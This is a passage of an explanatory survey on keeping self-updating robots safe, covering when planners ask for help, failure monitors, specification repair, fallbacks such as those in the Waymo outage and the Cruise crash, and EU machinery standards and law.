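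Larger models don't reliably ask on their own. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), models followed sometimes ambiguous instructions for placing pieces. Working from images, GPT-5 asked for clarification in 16.7% of turns, the older GPT-4.1 in 3.5% and the newer GPT-5.5 in 6.2%, so newer models don't necessarily ask more. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini asked more often when it was uncertain, while whether the Qwen2.5-VL models asked had little to do with their uncertainty. People's answers rarely improved the results, because many of the questions were uninformative. A separate rule for when to ask, like KnowNo's, therefore still seems useful, but the questions also need to be informative.

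### When the new situation is unlike the old ones

The argument about ranks assumes that the new situation is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration cases. An unforeseen event breaks this assumption. Suppose the designers calibrated the search robot on 400 ordinary rooms, and room1 now has a gas leak. If the description of the scene doesn't mention gas, the language model may give "search room1" a confidence of 0.97. Only that option then remains, so the robot goes in without asking. Option E, "an option not listed here", doesn't help, because nothing in the description makes it likely.

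Much smaller changes can have the same effect. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changed conditions, different operator behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors among the reasons conformal guarantees don't strictly hold once a robot is in use. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) write that the guarantees "collapse". Updating the planner is another cause. If a user teaches the robot to push doors, the 400 calibration cases still describe a robot that couldn't, so somebody should collect new ones.

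One of several replies is to leave a margin. In the simplest version, designers assume that changing conditions will shift the probability of any event by at most 5 percentage points. To keep a success rate of 85%, they calibrate for 90% and use the 361st score instead of the 341st, so the robot asks for help more often. Rahaman and colleagues combine such a margin with a measured quantity, such as traffic density. A generative model produces synthetic data for the current density, and the planner recalibrates on that data. In a crowd simulator, a method calibrated only once led to more safety violations than theirs.

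This works well for changes that designers can name and measure. But they have to choose the size of the margin in advance, and they have no basis for choosing it for an event nobody foresaw. A gas leak, for example, may not change any of the measured quantities.

Another response is to keep recalibrating the robot during use. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) adjusts the threshold whenever a person supplies the correct answer, even if only occasionally. The robot can then adapt to gradual changes, such as wear in its gripper. Rahaman and colleagues object that adaptive methods guarantee only an average over time. A robot could meet a 95% average over a month and still make most of its errors in the hour after a power failure.

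The guarantee may also often hold in practice where the proof no longer applies. Wang and colleagues calibrated their planner in a world of keys, balls and boxes, then tested it on 80 missions with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars. It included the correct plan in 98.1% of them, above its 95% target. But the actions and the kinds of mission were the same, and the new grid was smaller. Liang and colleagues tested KnowNo on 100 new scenes with a target of 85%. It reached 85% with GPT-4 but fell to 80% with GPT-3.5, a shortfall that could easily be chance with so few scenes. These results suggest that new objects do limited harm, but they provide little evidence about new kinds of events.

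### Detecting failure while a learned policy runs

Before a step begins, KnowNo decides whether to ask for help. A robot running a learned policy also needs checking while it moves, but the policy has no action model whose conditions a monitor could test. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of failure in the policy's neural network. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small detector on the network's internal activations during successful and failed runs. The detector produces a failure score at each moment and raises an alarm if the score is too high.

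What counts as too high depends on the stage of the task, since grasping usually looks riskier than reaching. *SAFECAST* (2026), which builds on SAFE and aims at changed conditions, sets the threshold at time *t* to

*δ*(*t*) = *μ*(*t*) + *q*

where *μ*(*t*) is the typical score at that time and *q* is a margin from conformal prediction on successful runs. If the typical score is 0.2 while reaching and 0.4 while grasping, and the margin is 0.15, the alarm sounds above 0.35 and 0.55.

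Calibrating a detector on successful runs limits false alarms but does not guarantee that the detector will catch failures. If designers choose a limit of 5%, at most about 5% of successful runs will set off the alarm, as long as conditions stay the same. A detector that produced random scores would also meet this limit, but would catch only about 5% of failures.

Even a good failure detector can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs fail, the detector catches 80% of those failures, and 5% of successful runs set off the alarm. That gives 40 true alarms and about 48 false ones. If the robot calls a person at every alarm, she will find nothing wrong more than half the time and may start to dismiss the calls.

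Warning time also matters, because an alarm after the glass has fallen is no use. Lowering the threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) measures earliness as the average time of detection in failed runs, counting only the failures that the monitor caught. This measure is reasonable but should be read alongside the detection rate, because a monitor that caught only one failure in ten would still score well if it caught those failures early. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses a more informative measure, which compares the time of the alarm with the time the failure began.

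Some detectors try to gain time by looking ahead. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) predicts what a proposed action will lead to and estimates the risk before the robot performs it, and uses a second detector to judge the current camera image. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) also combines two detectors and raises an alarm if either one does. This catches more failures, but if each detector has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the combined rate can be as high as 10%. The researchers tested *VLA-FAIL* against three older methods on six real tasks, with about 80 runs per policy. The older methods were too slow to run live, so the researchers applied them to recordings.

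Identifying what went wrong is much harder than noticing that something did. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested this on a real robot, where random guessing would name the right type of failure 20% of the time. Three versions of the detector were right in 54% to 57% of cases on tasks seen in training, but in only 13% to 22% on new tasks, which is no better than guessing. A robot in an unfamiliar situation may therefore be able to raise an alarm, but it shouldn't rely on a diagnosis like this to choose its own remedy. It needs help from a person, or a response that is safe whatever the cause.

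### When every robot asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights at major junctions. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Videos showed several of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but that a car may occasionally request a "confirmation check" before it proceeds. During a power outage one Saturday, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions. But they made so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited for answers in streets that were already congested. Waymo eventually paused the service, directed its cars to pull over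 and brought them back to their depots in waves.

Each request may have been sensible on its own, but the cars all had the same reason for doubt at the same time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet has 1,000 cars and its staff can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car asks once an hour, which makes about 17 requests a minute, and nobody waits long. In a power cut, each car asks after every 10 minutes of driving. The staff can keep only about 400 cars moving at a time, while the other 600 stand in the street and wait about 15 minutes for each answer.

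Average help rates, such as KnowNo's 67%, don't measure this problem, because they come from tests of one robot at a time with a person always ready to answer. An unforeseen event can make many robots uncertain at once, and it may also keep the helpers busy or cut them off. Ho argues that an autonomous system can't depend on an operator to step in at every failure.

Waiting cars can also block each other, as some of the robotaxis did, according to an analysis from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society. Staff might have had to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the remote-help system treats every car as independent.

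Waymo wrote that it had set up the confirmation checks out of caution in its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It responded by sending the whole fleet more information about power cuts, so that the cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This updates the cars' information about their surroundings and replaces thousands of separate requests for confirmation, but it also removes some of the human checks. The cars made the 7,000 crossings with those checks available, so the crossings, though encouraging, are weaker evidence of how safely the cars will cross without them. If the shared information is wrong, for instance because power has returned to only some streets, every car will have the same error at once.

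## What can be guaranteed when plans and models change

A person can't always answer a robot's question in time, so designers also look for a proof that the robot will stay safe without help. Any such proof about a robot in the real world has the same form:

if the assumptions hold, the robot stays safe

A proof that a robot is safe might assume that the brakes work, the floor is dry and the sensors detect everyone within 5 metres. If someone spills water on the floor, the proof is still correct, but it no longer applies to the robot. Unexpected events often break such assumptions, so a guarantee that depends on them tends to lapse when people most need it.

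A proof about one action model doesn't cover an updated version. Designers can either redo the proof after every change or prove a property that doesn't depend on the planner.

### Controllers generated from a specification

In reactive synthesis, engineers write a specification in logic and a program generates a controller that meets it. Unlike an ordinary plan, the controller has a response ready for everything the environment may do within the stated assumptions. The specification is an implication:

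(*A*₁ and *A*₂ and …) → (*G*₁ and *G*₂ and …)

Each *A* is an assumption about the environment, and each *G* is something the robot must guarantee. Much of the work on robots uses GR(1), a restricted temporal logic, because synthesis from unrestricted temporal logic takes far too long.

A specification of the form "if the assumptions hold, the robot does its task" is satisfied by any behaviour once a single assumption fails, because an implication is true whenever its first part is false. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that must keep visiting every room, provided that every door keeps opening. If one door stays shut for good, the robot meets its specification even if it never cleans anything again. The robot can also cause this itself by parking in front of a door so that the door can't open.

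Krishna and colleagues' remedy is to prepare a strategy for every set of doors that might keep opening, and to allow only strategies that don't block doors. The robot switches between the strategies as it learns which doors open. With ten doors, it would need 2¹⁰, or 1,024, strategies. They proved that the robot eventually settles on the best strategy, and in their tests it did so within a few hundred steps. But this proof, too, holds only if the robot's movements don't affect which doors keep opening and there is a limit to how long each of those doors stays shut.

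A controller can also meet its specification and still fail to get the robot to its goal. In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) generated controllers for tasks that included making coffee and flying a quadcopter, and compared several ways of specifying how the robot should retry failed actions. One of these could produce formally correct controllers that could get stuck in a loop and never reach the goal. Their software therefore checks every generated controller for such loops and for deadlocks, and does not install any that fail.

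### Revising a specification after an assumption fails

A robot can detect a broken assumption and change its specification to match. Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024), in *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*, describe a robot that has to drive from an assembly area to a loading area. It can go through an aisle, and an obstacle stands in a parallel walkway. The specification assumes that the obstacle never moves. Before the robot sets off, the obstacle moves into the aisle, and the system responds as follows:

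1. A monitor compares the change with the assumptions and finds the one that failed.
2. The system stops the current action and relaxes the assumption, so that it allows the movement that just happened.
3. It checks whether any controller can meet the new specification. None can, because the robot's only driving skill goes through the aisle.
4. It searches for a new skill that would make the task possible, and finds a drive through the walkway.
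5. It generates a new controller and a new monitor.

The system also ran on a real robot that moved a cup between tables. When a stone turned up where the robot was going to put a block, the system took 0.4 seconds to relax the assumption, 16 seconds to find another place for the block and 1.1 seconds to generate a new controller. The robot had stopped its action for those 17.5 seconds, which is fine beside a table but might be unsafe in a road.

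The relaxed assumption allows only the change that the robot observed. In the example, the new specification still assumes that the obstacle will stay in the aisle, although it has just moved. If the obstacle moves back while the robot is in the walkway, the robot has to repeat the whole process, possibly from a much worse position.

Revising a specification can also remove a safety rule. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) gives the example of a controller that shares a data connection between two devices. The controller must grant access to any device that requests it, but never while someone has locked the connection. The specification assumes that nobody ever locks it. When somebody did, an earlier repair method deleted both this assumption and the rule against granting access during a lock. The resulting controller provably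 met the revised specification but ignored the lock.

Georgescu and colleagues search a wider range of revisions and prefer those that give up the least. One of their solutions assumes only that somebody will always unlock the connection eventually, which lets the controller keep every rule. In their case studies, they found revisions that preserved all the original guarantees. This is clearly better, but the new assumption must also be true. A program that searches for a provable specification will tend to find assumptions that make the proof work, whether or not they are true of the building. Designers should therefore mark some guarantees as fixed, so that the robot stops and reports a conflict instead of weakening them.

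Ordinary replanning can also break a rule that refers to the past, which is less obvious. In *Sampling-based path planning under temporal logic constraints with real-time adaptation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a robot has to pick up a box and drop it at an office before it picks up another. If it can't find the office and plans again from scratch, the new plan starts with picking up another box, which the rule forbids. A hospital robot that has to disinfect itself between two wards could make the same mistake. To avoid this, the planner needs to record the robot's progress on each rule, as the one in the paper does. The paper's stated assumptions include that the robot can always brake in time and makes no perception errors within its sensing range.

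### Language models that propose and rules that decide

The search for new skills becomes very slow in larger settings, and a language model can speed it up. In *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes new skills after an assumption fails, and a formal check accepts them only if some controller can then meet the specification. If the check fails, the system sends the language model a description of the problem in words and prompts it again, up to five times. The researchers tried 12 broken assumptions, three times each, and the system repaired 35 of the 36 cases, or 97%. Without the descriptions, it repaired 72%. The purely formal method reached its 50-minute limit on all the larger problems. When the researchers removed the limit for one of these problems, the formal method ran for over five hours and then crashed the computer.

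A similar division of labour works for everyday planning. Byrd, Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems*, let a language model choose actions but block any whose preconditions are not met. Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026), in *EvoPlan*, have a language model write and repair whole plans until a separate program confirms that they are valid. Both used ALFWorld, a text-based set of 134 household tasks:

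| Test | With symbolic rules | Language model alone | Symbolic planner alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (Byrd and colleagues) | 99% | About 60 points lower, averaged over six models | Not compared here |
| Ten tasks on a real four-legged robot (Byrd and colleagues) | 100% | 50% | 30% |
| ALFWorld, with goals worded differently from the action model (Nukapotula and colleagues) | 98.5% | 15–17% | 44% |

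The symbolic planner did badly in the last test because a goal might say "hot" where the action model said "heated", so no action seemed to achieve it. EvoPlan has the language model match the words first. But this happens before the program checks the plan, so if the match is wrong, the program will confirm a valid plan for the wrong goal.

These figures all measure whether the robot finished its task, not whether it caused harm. The taught rule for pushing doors lacks a precondition that nobody wrote down, so it would pass all these checks.

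### Keeping safety apart from the planner

If users can change the planner at any time, it is safest for the proof of safety not to rely on it. The Simplex architecture, a well-known design, pairs a complicated controller that normally drives the robot with a simple one that takes over when needed. The simple controller might only be able to brake and hold still, which makes it much easier to verify. A small monitor switches to the simple controller while it can still bring the robot to safety.

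The monitor has to act early enough, and the distance this takes follows from the robot's speed, its braking and any delay before it brakes:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

For a robot that drives at 1.5 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s², this gives:

| What happens before the robot brakes | Stopping distance |
|---|---|
| It brakes at once | 1.1 m |
| It reacts after 0.22 seconds | 1.5 m |
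| It keeps moving through 2 seconds of replanning | 4.1 m |
| It keeps moving through 18 seconds of replanning | 28.1 m |
| It brakes at once, but a slippery floor halves its braking | 2.3 m |

On a real wheeled robot, Nukapotula and colleagues measured median times of 0.22 seconds for a quick change of route and 18 seconds for a complete new plan. A robot among people can't wait for the complete plan before it slows down. If it can see only 2 metres ahead, for instance near a corner, and keeps moving through 2 seconds of replanning, it must drive no faster than about 0.8 m/s.

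Under the Simplex design, users can teach the robot new actions without affecting the proof, as long as they don't change what the simple controller relies on. If a user teaches the robot to pull a heavy trolley that halves its braking, the monitor will still hand over to the simple controller at the old distance, which is now about a metre too short.

A safety filter intervenes less drastically. It checks each action just before the robot performs it and replaces an unsafe one with the nearest safe alternative. One type, the control barrier function, uses a quantity *h* that is positive while the robot is safe, and limits how fast *h* may fall:

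d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α* × *h*

Suppose *h* is the distance to a wall minus a margin of 0.5 metres, and *α* is 0.5 per second. The filter then limits the robot's speed towards the wall to *αh*, whatever the planner requests. The robot may drive at up to 1.5 m/s when it is 3.5 metres from the wall and up to 0.5 m/s at 1.5 metres, and it must stop at the margin.

Nukapotula and colleagues built a filter that simulates each action five steps ahead and vetoes it if it would break a rule. To get the rules, they took recordings of acceptable driving, made altered copies with faults such as speeding or crowding, and had a program find rules that separated the two. One rule requires 0.48 metres of clearance. In a driving simulator, the filter cut collisions from 14 to 4 and slightly improved the overall driving score. In a simulation of robots moving among people, the share of runs that ended in a collision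 fell from 38.1% to 18.5% for one navigation program and from 30.1% to 5.2% for another.

These are large improvements, but the guarantee covers only the learned rules. The rules for moving among people flagged about 52% of 1,696 simulated contacts with people, and about 22% of the periods without any contact.

A filter can run out of safe actions as well. In one of five simulated factory missions, the robot collided with a pedestrian because the crowd around it left no acceptable new plan. Designers can reduce this risk by requiring every plan to end in a safe fallback, such as a stop in a clear space:

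1. The robot follows a plan that ends in a stop it has already checked, while the planner looks for a better one.
2. The robot accepts a new plan only if that plan also ends in a checked stop.
3. If no such plan arrives in time, the robot carries out the stop it already has.

A robot that starts with a safe stop available will then always have one, no matter how often it replans or who edits the planner. But the check has to allow for moving people. Someone walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s covers 2.25 metres in the 1.5 seconds the robot takes to brake, so the robot needs a gap of about 3.4 metres instead of 1.1. A 3.4-metre gap is still too small if a child runs towards the robot at 3 m/s.

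### Checking an update before use

Safety controllers handle collisions well because speed and distance are easy to measure. They don't help much with a robot that gives a patient the wrong medicine. For hazards like that, designers have to check the update itself. Whether a change also needs new legal approval is a separate question. A sensible check has four stages, from the cheapest to the most realistic:

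1. *Fixed rules.* Engineers write a short list of rules that no user and no language model may change, such as "never enter a room with a gas warning". The system rejects any update that edits or deletes one.
2. *A search for plans that break them.* The system adds the update to a copy of the model, makes "a fixed rule is broken" the goal, and runs a planner. If it finds a plan, it has an example of what could go wrong. If it proves that no such plan exists, nothing the robot can do in that model breaks the rules.
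3. *Simulation.* The robot tries the new action in a simulated building, including versions with unusual conditions.
4. *Limited use.* One robot uses the action at low speed and low force, with a person watching, before the rest of the fleet receives it.

The search should cover the complete model, not just the new action, because two updates that are each safe alone can be dangerous together. For example, pushing doors may be safe for an empty robot, and pulling a patient on a trolley may be safe through open doors, but with both updates the robot may take the patient through a swinging door. The search also has to start from every situation the robot could be in. If it starts only from the current facts, and nobody is behind door1, it won't find plans in which the robot pushes the door into someone standing there later.

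Whether these checks catch a missing precondition depends on where else the condition appears:

| The missing condition | Example | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a fact for it, and a fixed rule covers it | The room must have no gas warning | The search |
| The model has no fact for it, but the simulator represents it | The door must open away from the robot | Simulation |
| Neither represents it, but it matters often | The doormat must lie flat, or it jams the door | Limited use |
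| Neither represents it, and it rarely matters | Nobody may be lying behind the door | Probably nothing, unless a person thinks of it |

The last row is the most worrying. If someone is behind the door in one push out of 1,000, a trial of 100 pushes has a 9.5% chance of including such a case. A 95% chance would require about 3,000 pushes, and somebody would have to stop the robot in time when the case came up. For this kind of gap, asking several people what could go wrong is probably more effective than running more trials. Once somebody has thought of the hazard, engineers can add a fact and a fixed rule, which moves the hazard to the first row.

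### RoboSAPIENS

RoboSAPIENS, a European research project, aims to build such checks into robots that adapt themselves while in use. It starts from a standard loop for self-adapting software, in which a program monitors the system, analyses any problem, plans a change and carries it out, using a shared store of knowledge. The project adds a step called "Legitimate" between planning a change and making it. In this step, the robot tests the change on a digital twin, a simulated copy of itself and its surroundings, and may also use formal proofs or small experiments on the real machine.

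Suppose a robot that takes apart old laptops can't remove a screw. It works out a likely cause, plans to use another tool or more force, and tests the change in simulation. The robot applies the change to the real laptop only if the simulation shows that it is safe.

Every command from the adaptation loop must also pass a separate trustworthiness checker before it reaches the robot, because the Legitimate step can approve a change based on a false assumption. The checker also covers experiments that the robot runs to learn more. In one of the project's test cases, a ship steers a zigzag course so that the software can learn how the ship handles, which it may do only with enough open water around it. Other test cases involve laptop disassembly and fleets of mobile robots on a factory floor.

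Having two checks helps most if they use different information. If both rely on the same camera and map, one error can get past both. The most useful measurements of a design like this would be how many harmful changes it lets through and how many useful ones it blocks.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

All these designs assume that the fallback is safe. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a fallback seriously harmed a pedestrian. A human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then drove on with her underneath.

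The investigation reports that Cruise (2024) released include a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their separate timelines:

| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The other car hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software commands braking and steering |
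| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | It detects that one wheel is turning differently from the others, and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

After a collision, the taxi could either make an emergency stop in place or pull over to the outermost lane. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it had the taxi pull over. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map marked the lane's edge incorrectly, so the software rejected the position as a place to stop. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

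According to Koopman, the investigators identified no hardware or software faults. The fallback worked as intended, but it was meant for a different situation. A left-side camera showed the pedestrian's legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but never identified or tracked them.

Remote staff connected to the taxi within about five seconds, but by then it was already pulling over, because it had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again. Koopman argues that the taxi had enough evidence of a possible collision with a person that it should have needed at least the remote staff's permission to move. This seems right, because a human check does little good if the robot doesn't wait for it.

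A simple check on the taxi's wheels finally stopped it, and that check did not depend on detecting that a person was there. Without it, the taxi might have continued for up to 100 feet. This is a good argument for monitors that can react to a problem without identifying it, although this one took four seconds to act.

The first impact is more disputed. Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided it by braking the moment she landed in its lane, but not later, and judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman replies that the taxi had tracked her as she stood trapped in traffic in the next lane, and should have treated that as a warning.

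### Why stopping or pulling over is not always safe

The car industry calls the state that a fallback aims for a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that, despite the name, this means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and the risk need not be minimal. Every fallback has preconditions, just as ordinary actions do:

| Fallback | What it takes for granted | How it can do harm |
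|---|---|---|
| Stop and stay put | The robot is not pressing on anyone or blocking anything important | It pins a person, or blocks a fire exit |
| Move out of the way | The path is clear, and nothing is caught on the robot | It drags someone, as in San Francisco |
| Cut the power | The robot and its load stay up without power | An arm drops a patient or a pan of hot oil |
| Call a person and wait | Someone answers in time | Many robots call at once, as Waymo's taxis did in the power cut |

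Even the taxi's final stop was harmful, because one of its tyres came to rest on the pedestrian's leg. A rule never to move after a collision would have prevented the dragging, but it would be deadly for a car that stalls on a railway crossing.

The robot therefore has to choose a fallback, often just after something has shown that its model of the world is wrong. It should compare the options across all the plausible explanations, not just the most likely one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car estimates a 90% chance that it has had a side impact and a 10% chance that someone is underneath. Staying put has a penalty of 1 in either case, because it blocks the lane. Pulling over has no penalty after a side impact but a penalty of 100 if someone is underneath, so its expected penalty is 0.1 × 100 = 10. The car should stay where it is unless it can bring the chance that someone is underneath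 below 1%.

This calculation works only if the software considers that someone might be under the car. Designers can't list every situation, but they can ask what would make each fallback dangerous and give the robot a direct way to check for it, such as a sensor under the car. They should do this again when the robot's abilities change. Cutting the power may be a good fallback for an arm that sorts parcels, but if someone teaches the same arm to help patients out of bed, it needs a different fallback before it starts working with them.

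## How standards and law treat a robot that changes after sale

Machine safety rules developed around equipment that stays the same after its maker has checked it. Before selling a machine in Europe, the maker carries out a risk assessment, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets out in five steps:

1. Define the machine's limits, including its intended use and any "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning unintended use that results from predictable human behaviour.
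2. Identify the hazards.
3. Estimate each risk from the severity and probability of an injury.
4. Decide which risks need reducing.
5. Reduce them, preferably by changing the design, otherwise by adding protection such as a fence, and warn users about whatever risk is left.

The maker then documents the result, declares that the machine complies and attaches the CE mark. This works well for a welding arm behind a fence, because the arm in use is the one the maker assessed.

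If a robot's planner can be updated, the maker's safety assessment may no longer match the robot in use. The maker of a delivery robot that drives only through open doors had little reason to consider that the robot might knock someone over with a door. If a user then teaches the robot to push doors, the maker's declaration still describes a robot that can't push them. Robots that extend their own action models, as COWP and HUME do, raise the same problem without any person deciding to make a change.

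### Standards for three kinds of robot

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main robot safety standards. They are voluntary, but if the EU has officially listed a standard, regulators presume that a robot built to that standard meets the legal requirements it covers. The Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission, reported that in April 2026 the Commission was still preparing its first decision to list standards under the new regulation.

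| Standard | Robots covered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | New edition published in February 2025 |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots for personal and commercial use | 2014 edition, with a final draft of its replacement in the approval phase in mid-2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that must actively balance, including many humanoids | Committee draft in mid-2026 |

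A care-home robot falls under ISO 13482. The draft revision of that standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, deals with physical contact between robots and people but excludes medical uses. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, ISO's *Robotics*, excludes healthcare robots and any service robot that the public can get close to. ISO's draft for balancing robots, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, applies only in industrial environments, so it would not cover a humanoid in a care home.

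ISO 10218 and ISO 13482 are both based on the same kind of risk assessment as the law, so makers have to consider foreseeable misuse. Both require an emergency stop, which a person triggers, and a protective stop, which a sensor can trigger. Stopping a balancing robot is harder, because cutting the power may make it fall over. According to the proposal for the new standard, ISO's existing standards did not address the hazards of such machines.

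The standards offer less guidance on changes to a planner. OEM Magazine's *ISO Publishes New Industrial Robot Safety Standards* reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 adds cybersecurity measures, which should make it harder for outsiders to tamper with a robot. But an authorised user could still teach the robot a bad rule about doors without changing any protected speed or force limit. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 is more relevant because it requires that a robot's wrong decisions do not create an unacceptable risk, though the maker must work out how to achieve this for decisions based on rules that nobody has written yet.

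### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces its current machinery directive on 20 January 2027. In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), industry groups asked for a delay. They wanted at least 24 more months for the AI provisions, according to IBF Solutions, which sells safety software. The EU amended the regulation in July 2026 but kept the January 2027 date, as a later government paper published by the Northern Ireland Assembly confirms.

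Several of its requirements apply to robots that learn or take instruction. Some of these cover all machinery, and others cover only machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work with some autonomy.

| Subject | Requirement | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Reasonably foreseeable errors must not lead to hazardous situations | All machinery |
| New rules | The design must prevent changes to settings or rules, by operators or by the machine, that could lead to hazardous situations | All machinery |
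| Stopping | An emergency stop must work in every mode and must not create additional risks | Most machinery |
| Records | The machine must be able to log interventions and new versions of safety software, and keep the log for five years | All machinery |
| Limits | The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space | Self-evolving machinery |
| Correction | People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe | Self-evolving machinery |
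| Explanation | Where relevant, the machine must tell operators what it is going to do and why | Self-evolving machinery |

The law therefore requires makers both to let people correct a self-evolving robot and to block dangerous changes. Read literally, the second requirement could rule out teaching a robot to push doors, since almost any rule for pushing doors could lead to a hazardous situation. A more workable reading is that the maker must keep the robot safe whatever its users teach it, for example with a force limit that the planner cannot change.

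The maker's risk assessment must also cover hazards that may arise as a self-evolving machine develops, but only those that are foreseeable when it goes on the market and that result from its intended evolution.

For most robots, the maker can carry out the whole assessment itself, but it must involve an independent inspector, called a notified body, if a self-evolving system based on machine learning ensures a safety function, such as detecting people. If such a system is built into a machine, the inspector assesses only that system, according to guidance in the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026). An inspector might therefore examine the network that detects people but not the planner that decides to push a door.

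The meaning of "self-evolving" is also unclear. Intertek (2025), a certification company, argues that the term covers most machine-learning components, including those that stopped learning before the sale. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, which is drafting the official guide, reported a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions (*Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026*, 2026). Six months later the group still had no agreed text, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

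### The AI Act after the changes of 2026

Until this summer, a robot with an AI safety system was due to fall under both the EU's Machinery Regulation and its general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) largely removed this overlap by moving the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery out of the AI Act. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

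For about 18 months from January 2027, robots will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's own rules on self-evolving behaviour but not yet the additional AI requirements. The AI Act still matters for some uses. For instance, a care-home robot's function for recognising residents' emotions falls into a separate high-risk category, whose rules apply from 2 December 2027.

The July law also narrowed the definition of a safety component. An AI system now counts as one only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes systems intended solely for convenience, automation or better performance. A language model that plans deliveries would probably fall outside the definition, even though its plans determine which doors the robot pushes. The Machinery Regulation's general requirements for control systems would still cover it.

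### When a change makes someone the manufacturer

Someone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the legal duties of its manufacturer. They have to assess the risks, prepare the documents and declare that the machine complies. The old directive gave little guidance on which changes qualified, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*. Under the new definition, a change must meet all of these conditions:

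- Someone makes it, physically or digitally, after the machine has gone on the market or into use.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

The last condition makes the definition narrow, because whether a change counts depends on the remedy it requires rather than on how serious the hazard is. Suppose two care homes teach the same robot to push doors, and the maker foresaw neither change. In one home, the doors are solid, and an engineer concludes that the robot needs a new sensor, connected to its safety controller, to detect people behind them. That is a substantial modification. In the other, the doors have windows, and the engineer concludes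 that the robot only has to look through the glass with its existing camera before it pushes. That probably isn't a substantial modification, although a resident could be hurt just as badly in either home.

Even this example is debatable, because a new software check might count as a protective device. The regulation defines a protective device as any device other than a guard that reduces risk, and its list of safety components includes software. The official guide may eventually settle the question, but in April its drafters reported "slow progress" on substantial modification. None of the four chapters that the Machinery Expert Group endorsed on 5 November covers that topic.

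### Safety cases that stay current

A certificate covers the robot as it was on one date. A safety case is more useful for tracking changes, because it sets out why people believe the robot is safe. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place, with evidence for each claim. Part of the case for the delivery robot might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | After a user teaches it to push doors |
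|---|---|---|
| The robot goes only through open doors | Its action model contains no way to open one | False |
| It detects people in doorways | 2,000 test runs through open doors | Still true, but says nothing about people behind shut doors |
| If it touches someone, it stops before it injures them | Force measurements on its bumper | Unknown when a door hits the person |

If the software links each claim to the parts of the action model it relies on, it can flag all three affected claims as soon as the user adds the rule. Engineers can then recheck only those claims.

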